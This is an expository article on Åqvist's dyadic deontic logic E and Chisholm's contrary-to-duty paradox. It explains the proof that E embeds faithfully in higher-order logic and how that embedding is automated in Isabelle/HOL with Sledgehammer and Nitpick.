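# Åqvist's dyadic deontic logic E in higher-order logic: the embedding by Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent

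## Conditional obligation and Åqvist's system E

Deontic logic is the study of obligation and permission. System E, which Lennart Åqvist set out in 1987, is a deontic logic for conditional obligations such as "if you have hurt your friend, you ought to apologise". In *Åqvist's Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2019) translated E into higher-order logic, a far more expressive classical logic that already has good theorem provers. They proved that a formula is valid in E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. They then ran the translation in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, so that a computer can look for proofs and counterexamples in E.

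The logic itself grew out of an old difficulty about people who break one duty and thereby come under another.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man whose neighbours need his help:

1. It ought to be that he goes to help them.
2. It ought to be the case that, if he goes, he tells them so.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them that he is coming.
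4. He does not go.

The duty not to tell is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once somebody has violated another obligation. Such obligations are common in law and ordinary morality, and include duties to pay fines, apologize or compensate. The four sentences in Chisholm's story seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the other three. A formal rendering should preserve both features.

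Standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot adequately express conditional obligation. It adds to propositional logic a one-place operator ○, read "it ought to be that". Its axiom K, ○(φ→ψ) → (○φ→○ψ), makes ψ obligatory whenever φ→ψ and φ are both obligatory, and its axiom D, ¬(○φ ∧ ○¬φ), rules out conflicting obligations. Because SDL has no separate notion of conditional obligation, it has to translate "if" as the material conditional →, which is true whenever its antecedent is false. The only choice is whether to put ○ outside the conditional, as in ○(φ→ψ), or inside it, as in φ→○ψ.

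Let g mean "he goes" and t mean "he tells". The rendering closest to Chisholm's wording is ○g, ○(g→t), ¬g→○¬t and ¬g. Axiom K gives ○t from ○g and ○(g→t), and modus ponens gives ○¬t from ¬g and ¬g→○¬t. Axiom D rules out having both ○t and ○¬t, so the set is inconsistent.

Moving an operator removes the contradiction but makes a sentence redundant. If the duty to tell becomes g→○t, it follows from ¬g alone, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. If the duty not to tell becomes ○(¬g→¬t), it follows from ○g alone, because g entails ¬g→¬t. Of the four possible combinations, the three consistent ones each use at least one of these redundant forms.

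Giving up axiom D doesn't help much either. We can still derive ○t and ○¬t, and in any normal modal logic of "ought" one such conflict makes everything obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* raises this objection and a subtler one, the "pragmatic oddity". In a parallel story about a broken promise, SDL yields a duty to both keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. In Chisholm's story the corresponding formula is ○(g∧¬t), a duty to go and help without telling anyone.

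### Worlds ranked from better to worse

SDL interprets "ought" by dividing possible worlds into good and bad ones. Once the man stays at home, every world still open to him is bad, and SDL cannot distinguish bad worlds from worse ones. In 1969, Bengt Hansson addressed this problem by ranking worlds by degrees. Åqvist recast Hansson's logics in a richer language that allows obligations to be nested and combined freely with factual statements.

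Conditional obligation is now a primitive two-place operator: ○(ψ/φ) means "if φ, then ψ is obligatory". A preference model ⟨W, ≽, V⟩ consists of a non-empty set W of worlds, a betterness relation ≽ on them (s ≽ t means that s is at least as good as t), and a valuation V that gives, for each atomic sentence, the worlds where it is true. Extend V to all formulas, so that V(φ) is the set of φ-worlds. The best φ-worlds are then

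opt(φ) = {s ∈ V(φ) : s ≽ t for every t ∈ V(φ)},

and ○(ψ/φ) is true when opt(φ) ⊆ V(ψ), or opt(φ) ⊆ ψ for short: all the best φ-worlds are ψ-worlds. Necessity, □φ, is true when φ holds at every world in W, and possibility, ◇φ, when φ holds at some world. Permission is the dual of obligation: P(ψ/φ) abbreviates ¬○(¬ψ/φ), so it is true when at least one best φ-world is a ψ-world. An unconditional obligation ○φ is short for ○(φ/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, and it concerns the best worlds overall. A formula is valid when it is true at every world of every preference model.

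E places no conditions on ≽, so betterness need not be transitive, and a world need not be at least as good as itself. E therefore also allows cases where no φ-world is best. In those cases opt(φ) is empty, and ○(ψ/φ) is true for every ψ, including contradictions.

There may be no best world when worlds are incomparable. Suppose there are two worlds, a and b, each at least as good as itself and neither at least as good as the other. Let p be true at both. The definition above, the opt rule, requires a best p-world to be at least as good as every p-world. Neither a nor b is, so opt(p) is empty. The rival max rule requires only that no p-world be strictly better, where s is strictly better than t if s ≽ t but not t ≽ s. Both worlds meet this condition. Now let q be true at a and false at b. Under the opt rule, q and ¬q are both obligatory given p, and neither is permitted. Under the max rule,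 both are permitted and neither is obligatory, which seems more sensible for two incomparable options.

In *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2021), the source of the two-world model, Parent notes that deontic logicians have often failed to distinguish the two rules. Hansson used max, while Åqvist and the 2019 translation use opt. The choice makes no difference when ≽ is total, meaning that of any two worlds at least one is at least as good as the other. Suppose s is a φ-world and no φ-world is strictly better than s. For any φ-world t, totality gives s ≽ t or t ≽ s. If t ≽ s, then s ≽ t also holds, since otherwise t would be strictly better. So s is optimal too. In *Report on “Axiomatizing Conditional Normative Reasoning”* (2024), Parent recommends maximality over optimality for anyone who wants to allow incomparable worlds.

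### A model of Chisholm's story

An example model has four worlds, one for each combination of going and telling, ranked strictly from best to worst. Each world is at least as good as itself and every world below it.

| World | He goes | He tells |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ (best) | yes | yes |
| w₂ | yes | no |
| w₃ | no | no |
| w₄ (worst) | no | yes |

Let w₃ be the actual world. The obligation to go, ○g, holds because the best world overall is w₁, where he goes. The obligation to tell if he goes, ○(t/g), holds because w₁ is also the best of the worlds where he goes, and he tells there. The obligation not to tell if he does not go, ○(¬t/¬g), holds because w₃ is the best of the worlds where he stays at home, and he does not tell there. Since ¬g is also true at w₃, all four sentences are true together and the set is consistent. The same three obligations hold at w₄, where he breaks both the duty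 to go and the duty not to tell.

Small changes to the model show that the sentences are independent:

- At w₁ the three obligations hold and ¬g fails.
- Move w₃ to the top, and ○g fails while the rest stay true at w₃.
- Swap w₁ and w₂, and only ○(t/g) fails.
- Swap w₃ and w₄ in the ranking, and only ○(¬t/¬g) fails.

Benzmüller and colleagues later checked both properties with a model finder. The pragmatic oddity also disappears, because ○(g∧¬t) is false when he tells in the best world.

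The consistency of Chisholm's sentences does not depend on E's lack of a counterpart to SDL's axiom D. The sentences are also consistent in Åqvist's stronger systems, which do rule out conflicting obligations under any possible condition. Those systems require only that the ranking be total and transitive and that every satisfiable formula have a best world, and the ranking above meets these requirements.

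### The axioms

E contains propositional logic, the modal logic S5 for □, which ranges over all worlds, modus ponens, and the rule that theorems are necessary. It also has six axiom schemata for obligation. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) explain most of these schemata by comparing them with more familiar principles.

- **COK:** ○(ψ→ξ/φ) → (○(ψ/φ) → ○(ξ/φ)). This is axiom K with a fixed condition φ in the background.
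- **Abs:** ○(ψ/φ) → □○(ψ/φ). The ranking does not vary from world to world, so a conditional obligation that holds anywhere holds everywhere.
- **Nec:** □ψ → ○(ψ/φ). Whatever is true at all worlds is obligatory under every condition.
- **Ext:** □(φ↔ψ) → (○(ξ/φ) ↔ ○(ξ/ψ)). Necessarily equivalent conditions trigger the same obligations.
- **Id:** ○(φ/φ). The best φ-worlds are φ-worlds.
- **Sh:** ○(ξ/φ∧ψ) → ○(ψ→ξ/φ). Part of the condition can move into the content of the obligation, as the antecedent of a material conditional. The label honours Yoav Shoham, apparently the first to discuss the principle, which resembles one half of the deduction theorem.

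Sh is the least obvious of these. To see why it holds, suppose every best (φ∧ψ)-world is a ξ-world, and let s be a best φ-world. If ψ is false at s, then ψ→ξ is true at s. If ψ is true at s, then s is a (φ∧ψ)-world that is at least as good as every φ-world, and so at least as good as every (φ∧ψ)-world. It is therefore a best (φ∧ψ)-world, so ξ is true at s, and so is ψ→ξ. The argument uses no property of ≽.

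The converse of Sh fails, and Chisholm's story depends on this. In the four-world model, ○(¬g→t) is true because the man goes in the best world, but ○(t/¬g) is false.

Deontic logicians have disagreed about Id. One instance is "if he does not go, he ought not to go", which seems to license any wrongdoing. In the semantics, it means only that he does not go in the best of the worlds where he does not go, which is trivially true. Parent counts Hansson, Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot among the defenders of Id.

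The axiom is also useful in proofs. For example, it helps prove the theorem of E that if ξ is obligatory given φ, and also given ψ, then it is obligatory given φ∨ψ. Since φ is equivalent to (φ∨ψ)∧φ, Ext and Sh turn ○(ξ/φ) into ○(φ→ξ/φ∨ψ). In the same way, they turn ○(ξ/ψ) into ○(ψ→ξ/φ∨ψ). Together these give ○((φ∨ψ)→ξ/φ∨ψ). Id gives ○(φ∨ψ/φ∨ψ), and ○(ξ/φ∨ψ) follows by COK.

Another derived rule of E is that if ψ entails ξ, then ○(ψ/φ) entails ○(ξ/φ). It has the unwelcome consequence that if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. This is Ross's paradox, which E inherits from SDL.

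### Detaching an unconditional obligation

Conditional obligations would be of little use if nothing unconditional ever came out of them. E allows one route and blocks another.

The permitted route, deontic detachment, goes from ○φ and ○(ψ/φ) to ○ψ. In Chisholm's case:

1. ○(t/g) is a premise.
2. ○(t/⊤∧g) follows by Ext, since g and ⊤∧g are equivalent.
3. ○(g→t/⊤) follows by Sh.
4. ○(g/⊤) → ○(t/⊤) follows by COK.
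5. ○(g/⊤) is the other premise, so ○(t/⊤) follows, which is ○t.

He ought to tell them he is coming, and in the model he does so in the best world.

Factual detachment, the inference from ○(ψ/φ) and the fact φ to ○ψ, is invalid. At world w₃, ¬g and ○(¬t/¬g) are true, but ○¬t is false because he tells in w₁. If the inference were valid, Chisholm's sentences would imply both ○t and ○¬t, the same conflict as in SDL. Given Id, every fact would also be obligatory, because ○φ would follow from φ and ○(φ/φ).

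E also blocks strengthening the antecedent, the step from ○(ψ/φ) to ○(ψ/φ∧χ). Otherwise ○t would give ○(t/¬g), which conflicts with the duty not to tell. A conditional obligation can therefore have exceptions, but adding premises in E never removes a conclusion. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, adds a mechanism for withdrawing derived obligations.

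The man at w₃ is not going, so the advice he could use is "don't tell them you're coming". Because E blocks factual detachment, this holds only as a conditional obligation, and his unconditional obligation is still to go and to tell. José Carmo and Andrew Jones, whose rival logic the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, require any solution to the paradox to yield both an ideal obligation and an actual one.

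E can detach ○¬t if staying at home is necessary, not merely true. Given □¬g, the condition ¬g is equivalent to ⊤, so Ext turns ○(¬t/¬g) into ○¬t. But Nec then also yields ○¬g, and ○g and ○¬g can both hold only if there is no best world. So E cannot describe, except vacuously, a man who can no longer go but ought to have gone.

### Completeness

Soundness is easy to prove for E, since none of its axioms depends on a property of ≽. Completeness, the claim that the axioms prove every valid formula, took much longer. Åqvist left it open in 1987 and again in 2002 for models with a reflexive ≽ (every world is at least as good as itself) and the opt rule. Parent proved in *Completeness of Åqvist's Systems E and F* (2015) that, under either rule, E is complete for the class of all preference models, the class of reflexive ones, and the class of total ones, so requiring reflexivity or totality adds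 no theorems.

The proof uses a different kind of model, in which a selection function f picks out a set f(φ) of φ-worlds as the best. E was already known to be complete for such models, provided that f(φ) contains only φ-worlds, f gives the same set for formulas true at the same worlds, and any world in f(φ) that satisfies ψ is also in f(φ∧ψ). Parent had to recover a betterness relation from f. For each world a, consider the sets V(φ) that contain a although a is not in f(φ). Let g choose one world from each of these sets, and call the chosen worlds g's list. The new model's worlds are the pairs (a, g), and (a, g) is at least as good as (b, g′) unless b is on g's list. A φ-world a then belongs to f(φ) exactly when some copy (a, g) has no φ-world on its list, which makes that copy optimal among the φ-worlds.

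Parent then makes the relation total by replacing each world a with infinitely many copies (a, 0), (a, 1), (a, 2) and so on, and ranking (a, n) at least as good as (b, m) if a ≽ b or n ≥ m. Any two copies are comparable because either n ≥ m or m ≥ n. The same formulas stay true under the opt rule. If b was not at least as good as some c, then each copy (b, m) is not at least as good as (c, m+1), so no copy of b can be optimal in a set that contains the copies of c. In the earlier example of two incomparable worlds, every copy of a now has a strictly better copy of b, and vice versa, so there is still no best world. Since the opt and max rules agree on total relations, the result also holds for the max rule.

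The two rules can thus give different results in a particular model and still validate exactly the same formulas. Parent concludes that the language is too weak to distinguish optimality from maximality, at least at this level of generality.

Parent's 2024 report describes joint work with Ciabattoni and Olivetti that places deciding validity in E in co-NP, as it is for propositional logic. Every invalid formula has a countermodel of polynomial size. The result relies on all worlds sharing one ranking, which is the feature behind Abs.

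Åqvist's two stronger systems, F and G, extend E. F adds the axiom D*, ◇φ → (○(ψ/φ) → P(ψ/φ)), which rules out conflicting obligations under any condition that is possible. G adds to F the axiom Sp, (P(ψ/φ) ∧ ○(ψ→ξ/φ)) → ○(ξ/φ∧ψ), which adds the converse of Sh when ψ is permitted given φ.

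## The translation into higher-order logic and the proof that it is faithful

The truth conditions of E involve only worlds, sets of worlds and one relation between worlds. Higher-order logic (HOL) can express all of these, so Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent translate a formula of E by writing its truth condition in HOL.

### Higher-order logic

HOL here means the theory of types that Alonzo Church published in 1940. Every expression, or term, has a type. The translation uses two basic types: o, for the truth values true and false, and i, for individuals, which here are possible worlds. If α and β are types, α→β is the type of functions from α to β. (Between formulas, the arrow is still the material conditional.) A term of type i→o takes a world and returns a truth value, so it represents a set of worlds. A relation between worlds has type i→i→o, since it takes one world, then another, and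 returns a truth value.

λ-abstraction builds new functions. If p and q have type i→o, then λx.(p x ∧ q x) is the function that returns true for exactly the worlds x where p and q both return true. Applying it to a world a replaces x with a and gives p a ∧ q a. This step is called β-reduction. The formulas of HOL are the terms of type o, and its quantifiers can range over objects of any type, including sets of worlds.

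In a standard model of HOL, the type α→β contains every function from α to β. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no proof system can be both sound and complete for standard models. In 1950 Leon Henkin introduced a wider class of models, in which α→β may lack some functions as long as every term still has a denotation. Any set of worlds that a λ-term describes must therefore be present, but others can be missing. Because this class includes more models, fewer formulas are valid in all of them, and there are sound and complete proof systems for this notion of validity.

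### The translation clauses

Benzmüller and colleagues map each formula φ of E to a term ⌊φ⌋ of type i→o, which stands for the set of worlds where φ is true. Each atomic sentence p becomes a constant of type i→o. One further constant, r, has type i→i→o and stands for betterness, so that r s t means s ≽ t. After β-reduction, the clauses are:

- ⌊p⌋ = p
- ⌊¬φ⌋ = λx. ¬(⌊φ⌋ x)
- ⌊φ∨ψ⌋ = λx. (⌊φ⌋ x ∨ ⌊ψ⌋ x)
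- ⌊□φ⌋ = λx. ∀y (⌊φ⌋ y)
- ⌊○(ψ/φ)⌋ = λx. ∀w ((⌊φ⌋ w ∧ ∀y (⌊φ⌋ y → r w y)) → ⌊ψ⌋ w)

The condition on w in the last clause is the opt rule, which requires w to be a φ-world at least as good as every φ-world. The last two clauses don't depend on the variable x, because necessity and conditional obligation don't vary from world to world.

Validity needs one more operator, vld = λA. ∀s (A s), which takes a set of worlds and returns true if the set contains every world.

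Take Chisholm's second sentence, ○(tell/go). Officially, the obligation operator is a HOL function that takes the condition A and then the content B:

○ = λA. λB. λx. ∀w ((λv. (A v ∧ ∀y (A y → r v y))) w → B w)

Unfolding vld⌊○(tell/go)⌋ goes as follows.

1. ⌊○(tell/go)⌋ is the term ○ go tell.
2. Replace A by go and B by tell: λx. ∀w ((λv. (go v ∧ ∀y (go y → r v y))) w → tell w).
3. Apply the inner function to w: λx. ∀w ((go w ∧ ∀y (go y → r w y)) → tell w).
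4. Apply vld, which replaces λx by a universal quantifier: ∀s ∀w ((go w ∧ ∀y (go y → r w y)) → tell w).
5. Drop ∀s, since s occurs nowhere else: ∀w ((go w ∧ ∀y (go y → r w y)) → tell w).

In the four-world model of Chisholm's story, only w₁ meets the condition on w, and in w₁ the man tells his neighbours he is coming, so the formula is true.

E is decidable and HOL is not, but E translates into a decidable fragment of HOL. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, answer the objection that such a translation makes an easy problem hard. They reply that decidable problems can fall in decidable fragments of HOL, which provers then hand to specialised tools. Their example is a modal formula whose translation lies in the guarded fragment of first-order logic, where an atomic formula has to restrict each quantifier. The obligation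 clause does not have that form, because go y restricts y without mentioning w. But the result of step 5 is still first-order, since it quantifies only over worlds, and it uses only two variables, which nested obligations can reuse. It therefore belongs to the two-variable fragment of first-order logic, which is decidable.

### The theorem and its proof

The embedding is faithful, which means that for every formula φ of E,

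φ is valid in all preference models if and only if vld⌊φ⌋ is valid in all Henkin models.

Benzmüller and colleagues call the right-to-left direction soundness and the left-to-right direction completeness. Soundness means that a formula is valid in E if its translation is valid in HOL, so a prover can't establish anything false about E. Completeness means that every valid formula of E has a valid translation, which a complete HOL prover can in principle prove. It also means that a HOL countermodel to the translation yields a countermodel to the original formula.

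The proof starts by turning a preference model M = ⟨W, ≽, V⟩ into a Henkin model H. In H, type i denotes W, the constant p is true of s exactly when s ∈ V(p), and r is true of s and u exactly when s ≽ u. The function types can contain any selection of functions that gives every term a denotation, and taking all functions always works.

The main lemma is that a formula δ is true at s in M if and only if ⌊δ⌋ x is true in H when x denotes s. The proof is by induction on the structure of δ. The atomic case holds by the choice of H. For ¬φ, the term ⌊¬φ⌋ x reduces to ¬(⌊φ⌋ x), which is true just when ⌊φ⌋ x is false. By the induction hypothesis, ⌊φ⌋ x is false just when φ is false at s. Disjunction works the same way. For □φ, the term reduces to ∀y (⌊φ⌋ y), which is true just when φ holds at every world.

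For an obligation ○(ψ/φ), each of these statements is equivalent to the next:

1. ⌊○(ψ/φ)⌋ x is true in H when x denotes s.
2. ∀w ((⌊φ⌋ w ∧ ∀y (⌊φ⌋ y → r w y)) → ⌊ψ⌋ w) is true in H. This is β-reduction, and x has disappeared.
3. For every world u, the term ⌊ψ⌋ is true of u if ⌊φ⌋ is true of u and r is true of u and t for every world t of which ⌊φ⌋ is true. This spells out the quantifiers and connectives.
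4. For every world u, if u ∈ V(φ) and u ≽ t for every t ∈ V(φ), then u ∈ V(ψ). This uses the induction hypothesis for φ and ψ, and the interpretation of r.
5. opt(φ) ⊆ V(ψ), by the definition of opt.
6. ○(ψ/φ) is true at s in M.

Statement 4 uses the induction hypothesis at u and t, not at s, so the hypothesis must cover all worlds. The argument is the same if φ and ψ themselves contain obligations.

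The reverse construction builds a preference model from any Henkin model H. W is the domain of type i, s ≽ u holds when r is true of s and u, and V(p) is the set of worlds of which p is true. The result is always a preference model, because E allows any relation on any non-empty set. H is then one of the Henkin models that the first construction allows for this preference model, so the lemma applies to the pair. The first construction could not require all functions to be included, because H may omit some.

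Both directions of the theorem follow by contraposition. For soundness, suppose φ is not valid in E, so that φ is false at some world s of some preference model. By the lemma, ⌊φ⌋ is false of s in the corresponding Henkin model, so vld⌊φ⌋ is false in that model and therefore not valid in HOL. For completeness, suppose vld⌊φ⌋ is false in some Henkin model, so that ⌊φ⌋ is false of some world s in it. The reverse construction gives a preference model in which φ is false at s, so φ is not valid in E.

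### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns validity in propositional E under the opt rule. It also covers arguments with finitely many premises, since χ follows from φ₁, …, φₙ at every world exactly when (φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ) → χ is valid. It doesn't involve E's axioms or show how to turn a derivation in E into a HOL proof. Inferring derivability from validity requires Parent's separate completeness theorem for E.

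Isabelle's HOL is somewhat richer than the one in the theorem. For instance, it has a choice operator, which picks an element from any non-empty set, and Benzmüller and colleagues leave such operators out. If φ is invalid in E, the first construction with all functions included produces a standard model where vld⌊φ⌋ is false, and a standard model can always interpret a choice operator. So adding the axiom for choice can't make the translation of an invalid formula provable. The same reasoning shows that validity in standard models and in Henkin models coincides for translations of E formulas.

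In 2019 Benzmüller and colleagues left systems F and G, the max rule and quantifiers to future work. The max rule is the easiest of these to add. The condition on w becomes ⌊φ⌋ w ∧ ∀y ((⌊φ⌋ y ∧ r y w) → r w y), so w must be at least as good as any φ-world that is at least as good as w. In the obligation case, statement 4 then requires u ≽ t only for t ∈ V(φ) with t ≽ u, and the other steps stay the same.

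David Lewis's rule takes slightly more rewriting, because it does not refer to best worlds. It makes ○(ψ/φ) true if there are no φ-worlds, or if some world satisfies φ∧ψ and no world satisfying φ∧¬ψ is at least as good as it. The new induction case has to show that if H has such a world, so does M, and vice versa. This also works, because the induction hypothesis holds at every world.

Quantifiers over individuals, such as people, require another basic type and predicates that take an individual and a world. The lemma must then hold for every assignment of individuals to variables, and its proof by induction needs a new atomic case and a case for ∀. Both cases are routine if the same individuals exist at every world. Quantifiers over propositions can make the translation unfaithful, because a HOL quantifier over sets of worlds ranges only over the sets in the Henkin model. If the quantifier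 in E ranges over all sets of worlds, a valid formula can have an invalid translation.

For F and G, the obligation case doesn't change, but HOL needs premises about r. Transitivity is simple, since r and ≽ match world for world. Limitedness, the condition that every satisfiable formula has a best world, is harder. The natural HOL premise is that every non-empty *set* of worlds has a best member, which is stronger. Suppose the worlds are 0, 1, 2 and so on, each at least as good as itself and strictly better than the one before, plus a top world that is better than all of them. Let every atomic sentence be false everywhere. Every formula of E is then true at all worlds or at none, so every satisfiable formula has the top world as its best world, and the model is limited. But the set of numbered worlds has no best member, and every corresponding Henkin model contains that set, because λx. ∃y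 ¬(r x y) denotes it. A faithfulness proof for F or G with this premise would need a different countermodel in such cases.

### The embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic

A year before their paper on E, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, embedded Carmo and Jones's rival logic and proved the embedding faithful. That logic uses a neighbourhood semantics rather than a ranking of worlds. A function ob assigns to each context, understood as a set of worlds, the collection of sets that are obligatory in it. ○(ψ/φ) is true when V(ψ) ∈ ob(V(φ)). Two more functions, av and pv, give the actual and potential versions of each world. They provide two unconditional obligation operators, one relative to what is actually open to the agent and one relative to what is potentially open. The logic can therefore express both that Chisholm's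 man ought to go and that, as things stand, he ought not to tell.

The obligation clause for Carmo and Jones's logic, ⌊○(ψ/φ)⌋ = λx. ob ⌊φ⌋ ⌊ψ⌋, is shorter than E's, but the conditions on the functions av, pv and ob are harder to handle. For example, the empty set is never obligatory, and if Z is obligatory in X, it stays obligatory in any narrower context that is compatible with Z. These conditions have to be added to HOL as eight axioms, whereas E needs none. By the faithfulness theorem, φ is valid in Carmo and Jones's logic if and only if vld⌊φ⌋ follows from these axioms.

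| | E | Carmo and Jones's logic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of obligation | a relation between worlds | a function on sets of worlds |
| Constants besides atoms | r | av, pv, ob |
| Premises of the theorem | none | eight |

The two proofs follow the same plan, but the reverse construction is safer for E. A Henkin model may lack some sets of worlds, while ob must have a suitable value for every set, and one of its conditions concerns arbitrary families of obligatory sets. Benzmüller and colleagues omit the check, calling it "straightforward (but tedious)", but it looks harder than that because the HOL axioms constrain only the sets and families that the Henkin model contains. E avoids the problem because betterness is a relation between worlds, and a Henkin model contains all of its worlds.

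### Shallow and deep embeddings

Both translations are shallow semantical embeddings, which identify each formula with a HOL term for its truth condition. A deep embedding instead represents formulas in HOL as syntax trees built from atoms and operators, and uses a separate recursive function to define when a formula is true at a world.

The shallow approach loses information about syntax. For example, φ and ¬¬φ have the same truth condition, so their translations denote the same set, and users can't distinguish them or count their operators within HOL. But users can apply existing HOL provers with almost no extra work. Benzmüller and colleagues chose a shallow embedding for E because they wanted to automate practical normative reasoning, eventually with quantifiers, and thought deep embeddings were less promising for that.

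The choice of a shallow embedding also explains why Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent proved faithfulness by hand. The theorem relates a formula to its translation, but a shallow embedding contains only the translation. Stating the theorem in Isabelle would also require a deep embedding, which represents the formulas themselves.

### Machine-checked proofs of faithfulness

*Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller 2025) gives both a deep and a shallow embedding of propositional modal logic in Isabelle. A recursive function maps each deep formula to its shallow counterpart, and Isabelle proves by an automated induction that the two are true at the same worlds. This result corresponds to the main lemma of the 2019 proof.

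He did this for two shallow versions. In the "maximal" version, every formula takes the set of worlds, the accessibility relation, the valuation and the current world as arguments. In the "minimal" version, a formula takes only the current world, and the rest are fixed constants, as r is in the embedding of E. In a small test of automation, Isabelle's tools proved 36 of 38 valid statements with the minimal version, 34 with the maximal version and 33 with the deep embedding. Benzmüller notes that such simple examples don't settle the comparison.

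Quantifiers made the job much harder. Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL*, extended the method to first-order modal logic in which the same individuals exist at every world. They had to formalise substitution, including the renaming that keeps variables from clashing. Their minimal embedding also reaches individuals only through variables, which are countable, while a model may have uncountably many individuals. They therefore proved a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in Isabelle, by which every model has a countable part where the same formulas are true. They could then prove that a formula is valid exactly when its minimal translation holds under every choice of the fixed parameters, which corresponds to the full 2019 theorem and not just its lemma.

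Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL*, also covered a logic that quantifies over sets of individuals. They proved in Isabelle that the standard reading, where set quantifiers range over all sets, makes strictly more formulas valid than the general (Henkin) reading, where some sets may be missing. An extension of E with quantifiers over propositions would have to deal with the same difference.

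In May 2026, *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto 2026) described machine-checked faithfulness as demonstrated so far for propositional and first-order modal logic, but not yet for E, and made extending it to further logics a high priority. A machine check for E would be useful because the handwritten proofs contain slips. In the obligation case, the 2019 proof has a V where a W belongs, and the 2018 preprint swaps the two arguments of ob in the corresponding place. Both slips are easy to repair, and Isabelle would have rejected both. E should also be one of the easier logics to check, because it has no variables to rename and its only new induction case is the six-step one above.

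## Automated reasoning about violated obligations

LogiKEy, a framework for building ethical and legal reasoners on top of HOL, includes an Isabelle file of about 30 lines for reasoning in E. The file consists mostly of the translation clauses in Isabelle's notation. It also has a constant, aw, for the actual world, which allows a second kind of validity. A formula is globally valid if it is true at every world, and locally valid if it is true at aw. The choice makes no difference for a conditional obligation, since it holds at every world or at none. It does matter for a fact such as "he does not go", because asserting the fact globally makes it necessary.

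Users state a formula and call one of two tools. Sledgehammer passes it to several external theorem provers. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer returns a one-line command that Isabelle uses to rebuild and check the proof. If they all run out of time, the question stays open. Nitpick searches for a finite model or countermodel and prints its worlds, its betterness pairs and the sentences true at each world. The printout is hard for beginners to read, so LogiKEy has a tool that draws it as a graph. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026, *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*) use this tool with students of law and philosophy.

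### The 2019 tests

In 2019 Benzmüller and colleagues first used Sledgehammer to verify every axiom and primitive rule of E. This tests the code, which could contain a bug even though the translation on paper is faithful. But it doesn't rule out that the code also proves formulas that are not theorems of E. A faulty encoding that made every conditional obligation true would still satisfy all six of E's deontic axioms, so the tests also need countermodels to non-theorems.

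Sledgehammer also proved four laws about nested obligations that Belanyek, Grossi and van der Hoek had identified for the stronger system G. One of them is

○(φ/π∨(χ∧○(γ/η))) ↔ ((○(γ/η) ∧ ○(φ/π∨χ)) ∨ (¬○(γ/η) ∧ ○(φ/π))).

The inner obligation ○(γ/η) is true at every world or at none. If it is true, the condition reduces to π∨χ. If it is false, χ∧○(γ/η) is false everywhere, so the condition reduces to π.

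In G, laws like this help show that every formula is equivalent to one without nested modal operators. E can also eliminate nesting if □ is kept as a primitive operator, because □φ is also true everywhere or nowhere, so the same split into cases works for it. Benzmüller and colleagues report that the general result does not carry over to E, but only the definition of □ used in its proof fails. That proof defines □φ as ○(⊥/¬φ), where ⊥ is a contradiction, and Nitpick found a countermodel to this equivalence in E. If there are ¬φ-worlds but none is best, ○(⊥/¬φ) is true and □φ is false.

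Nitpick confirmed that Chisholm's four sentences are consistent, but the first model it found isn't very interesting. It has four worlds, and the man goes in none of them. The betterness relation only makes i₃ at least as good as i₁ and i₂. No world is at least as good as itself, so no world is best under any condition. Every conditional obligation is therefore vacuously true, including that the man ought to go and that he ought to stay at home.

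All the obligations in any list of conditional obligations can be made true in the same way, by leaving the betterness relation empty. A consistency check alone in E therefore reveals almost nothing about whether a set of duties makes sense.

Benzmüller and colleagues repaired the model by adding two constraints. Every combination of going and telling must occur at some world, and the model must satisfy limitedness, which means that every satisfiable condition has a best world. Together these constraints stop the three obligations from being vacuous, though limitedness alone would be enough. It guarantees a best world overall, where he goes, and in the actual world he stays at home. Both "he goes" and "he does not go" are therefore satisfiable, so each has a best world.

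The independence checks require more of a model. To show that ○g does not follow from the other three sentences, Nitpick needs a model where ○g is false, and such a model must have a best world. For each of the four sentences, Nitpick found a countermodel showing that it does not follow from the other three.

The last test was the Reykjavik scenario. You should not tell a secret to Reagan, and you should not tell it to Gorbachev. If you tell either one, you should tell the other, and you do tell Gorbachev. Nitpick found this consistent as well, and in this case an informative model is easy to build by hand. In that model, telling neither man ranks above telling both, which ranks above telling only one. You therefore tell neither man in the best worlds, and you tell both in the best of the worlds where you tell Gorbachev.

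### A decision procedure

Sledgehammer and Nitpick can both fail on the same formula. *Dyadic Obligations* (Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent, 2024) uses hypersequents to develop a method that always gives an answer for propositional E. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ lists formulas to make true on the left and those to make false on the right. A hypersequent is a collection of sequents, and in a search for a countermodel each sequent describes one world.

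The calculus uses an auxiliary operator, *Bet*, which is not part of E's language. *Bet* φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world ranked above it, so a best φ-world is one where φ and *Bet* ¬φ are true. To make ○(ψ/φ) false, the search adds a world where φ and *Bet* ¬φ are true and ψ is false. To make ○(ψ/φ) true, it has to ensure that at each world φ is false, ψ is true or some φ-world is ranked higher.

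Their example is the "gentle murder" puzzle, which consists of four sentences: you ought not to kill; if you kill, you ought to kill gently; killing gently is killing; and you kill. The search starts with one world, where you kill. Since you ought not to kill, that world cannot be best overall, so the search adds a better world where you do not kill. In the first world, "if you kill, you ought to kill gently" can hold because you kill gently. No further rule applies, and the two worlds form a model, which shows that the four sentences are consistent. A second search shows that the last three sentences do not imply a duty to kill.

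Each branch of the search is finite and ends either in an axiom, which closes the branch, or in a countermodel. This structure limits E's countermodels to at most on the order of n² worlds for a formula of length n.

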